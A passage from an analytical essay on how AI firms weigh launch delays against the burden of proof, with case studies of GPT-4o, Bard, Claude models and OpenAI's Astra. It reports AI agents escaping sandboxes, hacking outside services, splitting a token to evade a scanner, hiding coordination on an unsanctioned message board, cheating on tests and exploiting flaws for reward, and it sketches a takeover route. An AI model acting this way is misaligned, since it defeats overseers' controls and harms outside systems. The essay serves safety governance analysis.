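The strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour is from September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before the planned launch. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to push ahead without permission. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI had blocked a launch because of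 the model's behaviour, as promised. But the model had also done badly on alignment tests, so OpenAI's researchers had figures to support their concerns, which the testers of April 2025 did not.

The harder part of the promise was to stop a launch on unease alone, even when the figures look good. OpenAI appears not to have announced doing so, but this is only weak evidence that it never has, since a firm can quietly drop a minor update. Warnings on other subjects have fared badly since the promise. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), executives told two employees worried about security that tests had to move quickly to meet release dates.

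Outsiders have had little chance to check. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes and that it was still unclear who had authorised the April update. A subpoena may settle the second point, since 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

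### Google's launch of Bard

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and began to accept more risk.

Where Google had figures, it could openly lower the standard of proof. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) describes a December 2022 meeting where Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, discussed the scores products needed before release. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she said "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

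Much of the concern about Bard was not expressed in numbers. Employees who tried it found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and that some of its answers on scuba diving could get people killed. In February 2023, one wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

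In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21 and called it an experiment.

Gennai disputes this account. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that a group of senior leaders had then decided to go ahead with a limited launch, with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it had limited the release because of the internal debates. Some employees also thought the safety checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than rival chatbots. A Google vice-president later testified in an antitrust trial that the company hadn't rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, a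 claim that Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* ridicules.

The accusations come largely from unnamed employees, so it is hard to know how much Gennai softened the evaluation. But by her own account, reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. They could list dangers, but recommending a delay was not their job. The senior leaders who made the decision came from product, research and business.

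The reviewers were right that Bard made things up, but it is less clear whether Google was wrong to launch it. Neither outlet reported that anyone was harmed by following Bard's advice, and a limited release with warnings may have been a reasonable response to a chatbot that was often wrong.

### Why the measured side wins

In April 2025, the people who wanted to launch the new version of GPT-4o could show how many users preferred it and how often they came back. The testers who had doubts could only describe an impression. Nobody had to decide that flattery was harmless. The benefit was easier to defend in a meeting because only the benefit had numbers.

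A summary of test results can also leave out a risk that nobody has tested for. Suppose Heron passes all twelve of its developer's safety tests, but none of them checks whether it encourages delusions. A summary for the chief executive would probably report twelve passes out of twelve. If it listed delusions as a thirteenth danger with the result "unknown", the launch team would have to explain the gap. Firms mostly write tests for problems they have already encountered, so new kinds of harm are especially likely to be missing from the summary.

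The benefits are hard to set aside because they are often real. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). A firm that ignored such preferences would make worse products. The mistake in 2025 was treating a preference for the model as evidence that it was safe.

Software firms can fix problems after launch only if they notice them, which weakens one defence of launching first. According to The New York Times, a Microsoft executive wrote shortly before Google released Bard that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to "worry about things that can be fixed later". HH's flattery was so blatant that users mocked it within hours. The milder March version stayed in use, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

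### The warnings that came to nothing

The warnings about Challenger, GPT-4o and Bard are a biased sample, because people investigate a warning when a disaster or a scandal follows it, and not when the launch turns out fine. OpenAI had released several other major updates to GPT-4o, and it has not disclosed how many of those also felt slightly off to someone. If testers object to most releases, the firm learns very little from an objection.

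A warning can be worth heeding even when most such warnings are wrong. For example, a firm might have 100 updates, 10 of which have a serious hidden fault. If testers feel uneasy about 8 of the faulty updates and 27 of the 90 sound ones, 77% of their 35 warnings are false. If the firm delays all 35 updates for long enough to find any fault, it avoids 8 bad launches. That is worthwhile if a bad launch does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a delay. A week's delay to write a sycophancy test seems worthwhile when the alternative is a public rollback and possible harm to vulnerable users. Holding back a major model for months is much harder to justify.

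These numbers are invented, and firms seldom have real ones because few keep count of their testers' doubts. A firm that launches by default is well placed to start counting, because it launches most of the products that worry its testers. It could record each doubt before launch and check months later whether the tester was right. A firm that holds a model back learns less, since nobody finds out what the model would have done.

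## What happens when a firm must rule a danger out before it proceeds?

Testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update did not stop it because the testers would have had to show that it was harmful. A rule-out standard reverses this burden for any danger the firm has named in advance. If the firm cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it must apply safeguards or hold off, so the people who want to proceed without safeguards have to produce the evidence.

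Heron's laboratory trial shows how much evidence it can take to rule a danger out. With Heron, 12 of 30 novices succeeded, against 8 of 30 without it, a difference of 13 percentage points. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of the group without Heron to 37 points in favour of the group with it. Suppose the developer will skip extra safeguards only if it can exclude an improvement of more than 10 points. This trial can't exclude that, and couldn't have even if both groups had done equally well, because the interval would still have reached 22 points. Even with equal results, the developer would have needed about 150 novices in each group to exclude it.

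Under default-deploy, the worried staff lose the argument unless they get that larger trial done. A rule-out standard shifts that job to the launch team, which must otherwise accept the safeguards. These may be fairly easy to accept, because the standard doesn't always stop a launch. Depending on what the firm has decided in advance, it may only require a filter, tighter security or limits on who gets access.

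### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not established that the model had reached the threshold they were meant for. That threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to the announcement, Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 safeguards if a model had reached the threshold, and also if the firm had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

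The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been far enough below the ASL-3 threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than that model on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and was still investigating. Models could still be cleared under this standard, as Anthropic did clear Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model evaluated at about the same time. Anthropic also had to rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, and it did so.

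Anthropic called the decision precautionary and pointed out that its policy allowed it to err on the side of caution. That seems to understate the policy, which, as Anthropic described it, required ASL-3 unless the firm had determined that Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold. Whether ASL-3 was allowed or required, nobody had to prove that Opus 4 could help a terrorist.

The most visible safeguard was a filter made of separate language models, which checked users' requests and Claude's answers as they appeared and blocked a narrow class of harmful content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the filter, and could exempt vetted organisations with a legitimate need. To protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it introduced more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access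 to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to steal such a large file unnoticed. Anthropic did not design ASL-3 to stop state hackers who specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic expected the filter to block some legitimate questions and to need a "moderate" amount of extra computing, which it didn't quantify. About 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5 to 10% the standard called for. But the safeguards didn't prevent the release of Opus 4. Anthropic had started preparing them after its previous launch, when it saw that the next model might be hard to clear.

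Anthropic could remove the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold, so the burden of proof fell on anyone who wanted to remove them. That was hard to prove because the biological tests remained ambiguous. Almost a year later, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether its newest model had passed the equivalent threshold, and by then it was applying safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 as normal practice.

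### Claude Mythos Preview and a limit the policy didn't require

That newer model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and restricted them to cybersecurity work. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision not to release the model publicly largely to its hacking ability. In tests, Mythos Preview had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. The selected organisations could use the same ability to repair their software before attackers gained that ability.

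Anthropic's safety framework did not require the limit, as the firm said in a footnote to the system card. Under the framework, it had assessed the model for chemical and biological weapons, misalignment and the automation of research, and had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It covered hacking in a separate part of the card. Anthropic could therefore have released the model generally without breaking its own policy on these points.

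Mythos Preview is a weaker example of a rule-out standard than it may seem, because Anthropic was acting on working attacks on real software rather than on a doubt. Staff who wanted to limit access could have made a good case even if the default had been to deploy. By then, Anthropic had also moved away from the language of ruling capabilities in or out. The policy version it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall judgement of risk.

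Anthropic came closer to a rule-out standard for internal use. For the first time, it held back an early version of a model from widespread internal use for a 24-hour alignment review, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on February 24.

A day is little time to look for rare behaviour, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists errors the firm later found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic didn't think these errors posed significant risks with Mythos Preview, but it admitted that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It rated the overall risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Staff were using the model heavily, often as an autonomous agent, so withholding it from the public did not reduce the part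 of that risk that came from internal use. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the firm published its analysis of the model's risks later than its policy required.

In June, Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reserved Claude Mythos 5, which lacked those safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners. An Anthropic product executive called the launch "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Nobody had shown that the model's hacking ability was harmless, but Anthropic could sell the model because the safeguards kept most customers from using that ability.

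### OpenAI's Astra

The Astra case began with an accident in July 2026, when other OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It was also not monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI staff later disclosed that the agents had been leaving each other notes for months on a message board the company didn't know about.

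OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It then reviewed this work piece by piece to decide what could safely resume.

Astra, a more capable model still in development, had played no part in the attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets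 from start to finish.

OpenAI didn't know whether Astra could do either. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, while work that met them continued under closer monitoring. It also began testing its safeguards as though Astra were Critical. The company took these steps because its tests had failed to exclude the danger, which makes this a very clear example of a rule-out standard.

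On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run and many tasks involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold. Smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and designated Astra as Critical on September 1. By then, OpenAI had much stronger evidence. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software, Astra had found two other, previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led tests, it had broken out of a well-protected browser, and had gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

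On the day of this finding, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough and that it would release the model soon. A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features first, and more defenders would get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI had held back much of its work on Astra while it was unsure whether the model was Critical, but it had lifted most of that hold by the time of the finding and did not impose another.

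This is consistent, because OpenAI had improved the safeguards in between, but the decision to go ahead therefore depended on how good the evidence for those safeguards was. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems, as the models had done in July. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

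Finding zero attempts is impressive, but it doesn't rule out rare ones. Zero attempts in 100 independent tests, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, even if the model behaved the same way in real use. The large run was also meant to produce future versions of Astra, and good behaviour by the current version is only indirect evidence about them. By the time it released the model, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use.

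### Did the pause meet OpenAI's own rules?

The 2025 framework was still the published standard throughout. The table compares its main requirements for a Critical model with what OpenAI did.

| Required or expected in 2025 | What OpenAI did in 2026 | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Tightened security and monitoring before it designated Astra as Critical | Yes |
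| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for Critical models | Paused some Astra work and the largest run; continued other work under stricter controls | Only if the new requirements count as that specification |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Added isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Unclear; OpenAI described the measures but not a pass mark |
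| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical | Announced a rewrite on August 18 and designated Astra on September 1 | Apparently not |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Concluded on September 1 that the safeguards did so | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |

OpenAI's compliance is hardest to judge on the requirement to halt. The framework has no explicit rule for a model that might be Critical. OpenAI wrote that models it forecasts to be Critical need "extreme caution" and extra safeguards during development, but the halt appears under the Critical threshold itself. If the halt applies only once a model reaches that threshold, OpenAI acted in early August before it strictly had to. But Astra had its abilities before OpenAI finished measuring them. If it was already Critical in early August, a literal halt would have stopped all further development, and OpenAI stopped only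 some of it.

The halt is also easier to end than it sounds, because it lasts until OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, which it can do without showing that they work. Protection against safeguards that don't work therefore depends on the separate requirement to reduce the risk during development, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

Some critics thought OpenAI had acted too late. Platformer reported in July that AI safety experts saw the Hugging Face attack as a sign that the company's models were already Critical, since they had found and exploited an unknown flaw without human direction. If so, the halt was due in July. The experts may have been wrong about the threshold, because one successful attack doesn't show that a model can break into "many" well-protected systems. Under a rule-out standard, though, OpenAI would still have had to exclude Critical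 ability in the models that carried out the attack, which would have been difficult in the week after they had broken into five outside services. OpenAI continued to classify Sol as High. Its emergency restrictions after the attack partly answered this objection, though it did not present them as the halt its framework required.

Others thought the pause too limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* observes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that Anthropic had said days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios for *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and long-lasting than they had first thought. A columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic wrote in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was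 worse than we thought* that OpenAI's changes seemed like the least it could do. Forlini was more cautious, noting that outsiders could not judge the new measures well until OpenAI published a full account of the attack.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She argued that slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long or short that is. This is a good answer to people who think two weeks is obviously too short, but applying her test requires knowing what standard OpenAI was trying to meet.

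### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's emergency rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This applies a rule-out standard to the daily running of the company's models.

If the staff on duty can't work out what a model is doing, that is a reason to stop it. On the night before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly's lack of data weakened his case for a delay, but under a rule like OpenAI's it would have been a reason not to launch.

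OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects the activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond, so a model could carry on for up to an hour. The company requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools.

The rule lets an activity continue unless there is an alarm, and only then puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. The monitoring relies partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Forlini notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

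OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI doesn't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing it monitors. If it monitored a tenth of its computing, the monitoring would use about 2% of the total. OpenAI also reported "great cost" and research delays from the wider security work, but gave no figures. It warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Some of that work is defensive, so a safeguard against hackers can also slow down the people who repair software.

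### A test that new models keep failing

The main advantage of a rule-out standard is that a firm doesn't have to wait for proof of danger before adding protections. Anthropic had filters on Opus 4 while it was still investigating whether they were necessary. Under a default-deploy standard, it could have released the model with weaker protection and spent the same months investigating. If the filters had then turned out to be necessary, people would already have been using the model with the weaker protection.

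The standard works less well as models improve. Once models pass the quick tests and the slower trials end too late to help, the standard triggers for nearly every new model, so it no longer helps the firm tell dangerous models from harmless ones.

How much this matters depends on what the firm does when the standard triggers. Anthropic could reuse most of its filters and security controls on the next model, so a false alarm used some computing and annoyed some users. A pause in training sets a firm back far more, and does so each time. If a firm knows that every new model will trigger a pause, it has a strong reason to change the threshold or interpret it more narrowly.

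Firms can have a lot of room to interpret their own thresholds, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. One threshold in its policy covers models that could significantly help expert teams make new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met this threshold because they made such teams more productive in general. It decided that this was not the danger it had meant, and that it would probably reword the policy. Anthropic may well have been right, but it decided what the threshold meant after it knew how the model had performed.

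A rule-out standard also covers only the dangers that someone has thought to include. It would not have applied to GPT-4o's flattery unless OpenAI had listed sycophancy beforehand. Anthropic had to go beyond its policy to limit Mythos Preview.

The standard also does not determine what evidence should end a hold. OpenAI has not explained what staff must show to restart an activity after a real alarm. In August the company said it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before it began its largest run, and Pachocki wanted to be "extremely confident" that OpenAI understood its models' abilities. The run was under way ten days later. OpenAI reported that its new requirements were in place, but it did not say which result had led it to start the run.

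Anthropic's ASL-3 rules were more specific. Before releasing a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards, the firm had to test them and show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. But Anthropic deliberately left open how many hours testers should spend and what would count as a pass. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

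At the start of a hold, a firm can reduce the influence of market pressure by writing down the conditions for ending it. Heron's developer could require a trial with 150 novices in each group to rule out an improvement of more than 10 points before it removes the extra safeguards. It could separately decide to release Heron with the safeguards once outside testers have spent a month on the filter without finding a general way around it. Staff might still disagree about the conditions, but they would do so before anyone knew the results.

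## How do safety staff argue for delay when they have no probability?

Safety staff who want a delay can seldom say how likely a disaster is, so they point instead to things like an incident, a gap in the tests or a promise in the firm's own policy. Seven such arguments recur. Most of the public evidence comes from firms' own accounts and from outsiders, so it often shows which argument a firm accepted but not who made it.

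### The model has already done it

A single incident refutes the claim that a model can't or won't do something, though it doesn't show how often the model would do it. To count against a release, the incident must also have happened in conditions close enough to real use that it could happen again.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff told it to post some results only on Slack, but the rules of a public programming contest called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated computer it was running on, then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked it from using a login token. The model split the token in two, rejoined the halves later, and wrote in its reasoning that it did this to get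 past the scanner. OpenAI paused internal access because of incidents like these, but did not publish an estimate of how often they would recur.

Sceptics reply that people read too much into striking stories. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied too much on anecdotes and credited the animals with human traits. People made similar objections after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Alan Woodward, an outside expert, told Scientific American that the agent had not really been "running amok", and *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) blamed self-serving hype for steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing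 what it was told, but argues that misalignment was always going to work like that.

The objection is stronger against predictions about future models than against a short delay, because a model that breaks out of its sandbox to get a better test score has still broken out.

### No test covers this failure

If a failure is plausible and the firm's tests would give the same results whether or not the model had it, good results are no evidence that the model is free of it. They aren't evidence of danger either, so this argument can undermine the case for launching but can't show that the model is unsafe.

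OpenAI's existing tests had missed the long-running model's misbehaviour. While access was paused, the firm built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session rather than judging each action separately. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity and restored limited access.

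Some test is always missing, so a firm that always accepted this argument would never release anything. OpenAI even uses the same premise to support deployment, arguing that a firm should combine testing with limited, monitored use because "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". Staff can make a better case for delay by naming the failure and the time needed to test for it, since a general complaint about too little testing sets no end date. For example, OpenAI could have agreed to spend a week writing a sycophancy test for GPT-4o.

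### It happened with a similar model

An accident at one firm is evidence about another firm's model if the two firms use similar training methods and safeguards. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, applied this argument to his own employer. According to Platformer, he wrote that Anthropic should "act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to us", regardless of how severe its own incidents were.

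The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

Firms usually answer that their own case was different. Meta attributed its model's attack on an outside system to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Axios notes that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. These differences matter more for fixing the sandbox than for predicting what a model will do once it is outside the sandbox, since the models at all three firms went on to enter other people's systems.

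Safety staff also can't cite a precedent they haven't heard of. Xbow, a company whose AI agents look for security holes with clients' permission, disclosed in July that it had forgotten to switch on its guardrails during a test seven months earlier. Its agent hacked in and used stolen logins to explore the target's Slack workspace, Axios reports. If Xbow had published the incident at once, OpenAI's staff could have cited it before their own models got out.

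### A release can't be undone, but a delay can

If going ahead could cause permanent harm and waiting would only lose time, that is a reason to wait while useful evidence is still coming in. This argument doesn't settle how long to wait, and it applies to nearly every powerful model, so it can't show that one is more dangerous than another.

Safety staff have a stronger case for delay when a decision is hard to reverse. A firm can cut off outsiders' access to a model that runs on its own servers. METR points out that training is much harder to reverse, because thieves can steal the finished model's weights even if nobody uses the model. METR therefore wants firms to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models.

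The long-running model's post on GitHub was a harmless example of an action a firm could not undo. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

People who want to launch can reply that delay also causes permanent losses. A hospital that gets a useful model three months late doesn't get those months back, and a firm may never regain a lost lead. Safety staff therefore need to explain why the possible harm is worse than the delay, even if nobody can put a probability on the harm.

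### The safeguard is worth its price

Staff can ask for a safeguard without claiming that the danger is large. They only need to show that the safeguard is cheap and would reduce the risk by a worthwhile amount.

Strong evidence for this argument came only after the Hugging Face attack, which began in tests without OpenAI's usual product safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure during such a test. The firm also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

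Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten worried employees at a firm that is in a hurry and doesn't take misalignment seriously. They have so little influence that they can get only measures that need few resources, perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. If a measure makes anyone else's work harder, the firm will reverse it.

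Commenters on the essay thought even this was optimistic. One argued that the ten could do "approximately zero useful things" without making someone else's work harder, since even getting information means bothering other people. The same commenter put the likely share of computing at around 0.3%, but allowed that the ten might manage to monitor internal use after the fact. A safeguard that looks like little work to the people proposing it may be a lot of work for the engineers it affects.

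### The firm's own policy requires it

If a firm has promised to pause when a model reaches some threshold, staff need only show that the model has reached it. They don't have to show that the threshold was well chosen or that a disaster is likely, so the dispute becomes one about what the policy means rather than about danger.

Outside experts tried this in July 2026. One asked whether OpenAI disputed that the model behind the attack was Critical, and whether it would meet the safeguards for that level before proceeding. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI didn't answer the question, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). But in August Sam Altman defended the slowdown of Astra by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities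 outran safety, according to Axios.

This argument lasts only as long as the firm's promise does. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it rolled back that commitment in February 2026. A firm can also argue, sometimes correctly, that its policy is out of date. A promise helps staff most when the firm would be embarrassed to break it and hasn't had time to change it.

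### Experienced people are worried

Experts may notice a danger before they can measure it. Their worry counts for more if they have studied the system closely and can explain roughly what might go wrong.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of three outside researchers who spent six days investigating the Hugging Face attack, meets both conditions. Platformer quotes her conclusion that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her judgement of how far the agents' behaviour had gone, not a probability, and she explained how it could go further. The agents might set up a hidden, lasting operation inside the company, recruit later models to it and interfere with the systems meant to monitor them. Opponents can dispute these specific steps, while the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off gave them almost none to dispute.

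One rebuttal is that safety jobs attract people who are already worried, and that warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about doom, while another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. Both the investors and the people giving the warnings have their own interests.

Safety staff can argue for delay somewhat more effectively when many colleagues share their concern. In July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of tech companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which makes it hard to dismiss the worry as a fringe view inside the firms. But asking a government to prepare for a slowdown is a much smaller request than asking one's own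 firm to stop.

### Why a filter is easier to get than a halt

Safety staff often need less proof to justify a filter or a staged release than a delay, because it costs the firm less. Suppose Heron's developer could spend $3 million on a filter that would remove half the risk, or wait three months at a cost of $300 million and remove all of it. Suppose also that the feared accident would do $10 billion of damage and that the firm counts all of it, including damage to outsiders.

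The wait is worthwhile if the chance of the accident is above 3%, since 3% of $10 billion is $300 million. The filter is worthwhile above 0.06%. If the staff's estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, they disagree about the wait but should all support the filter, even without agreeing on the probability.

A staged release also produces evidence from its first users. OpenAI could therefore limit access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*) without deciding that nobody should have the model. But early users are a good test only of dangers that would arise among them, so a release to a few trusted companies won't show how criminals would use the model.

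Before the results of safety tests are in, staff can also ask for something less than a delay. In April 2024 a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team realised there would be little time to test GPT-4o. He and company leaders agreed on a "fallback plan" in case the evaluations turned up a problem, according to the Sun Journal. Leaders can agree to such a plan more easily than to a later launch date because they may never have to use it.

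### What staff lose by settling for less

If Heron's new filter removes half the risk, as everyone thinks, the three-month wait is worthwhile only when the original chance of an accident was above 6%, twice the earlier figure. If the filter removes only a tenth of the risk, the threshold should be about 3.3%, and a firm using 6% will reject some delays that it should accept. The burden of proof has also moved to the staff who got the filter added by pointing to doubts about Heron, because they now have to show that the filter isn't good enough.

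OpenAI's release document for Astra has an argument of this kind. It describes the safeguards and reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is relevant, but Sol had taken part in the Hugging Face attack, so Astra could be better aligned than Sol and still not be safe enough.

Safeguards can also leave the cause of the behaviour in place. OpenAI found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, used a security flaw to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that better safeguards would therefore not be enough as models improve. He said firms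 would have to fix the training, and "we do not know how to do that". OpenAI has since tried to fix it, for example by rewarding models for stopping when a task is impossible.

A firm may also loosen a safeguard once concern has faded. OpenAI made the first safeguards on its long-running model deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less. The company says the changes haven't weakened the safeguards. Staff who accept safeguards in place of a halt need a way to check such claims months later, when management will be paying them less attention.

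### Warnings that never reach the people in charge

Even a good argument for delay fails if it doesn't reach someone with the power to act. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

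On July 4, the agents disabled an internal software server by overloading it. The leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI therefore had a demonstration more than six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but it did not reach the people who could have weighed it.

Vaughan's research on NASA described a similar failure, in which the senior officials who approved Challenger's last flight had never heard of the launch restriction on its seals. This can happen without anyone suppressing a warning. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay, drawing on experience at Google, thinks information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works to prevent it.

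The default on June 27 was also to continue, so the staff on call had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

### Would catching an escape attempt make a firm withdraw its model?

In a 2024 episode of the podcast Consistently Candid, *#14 Buck Shlegeris on AI control*, Shlegeris argued that witnessing an escape attempt might not persuade a developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

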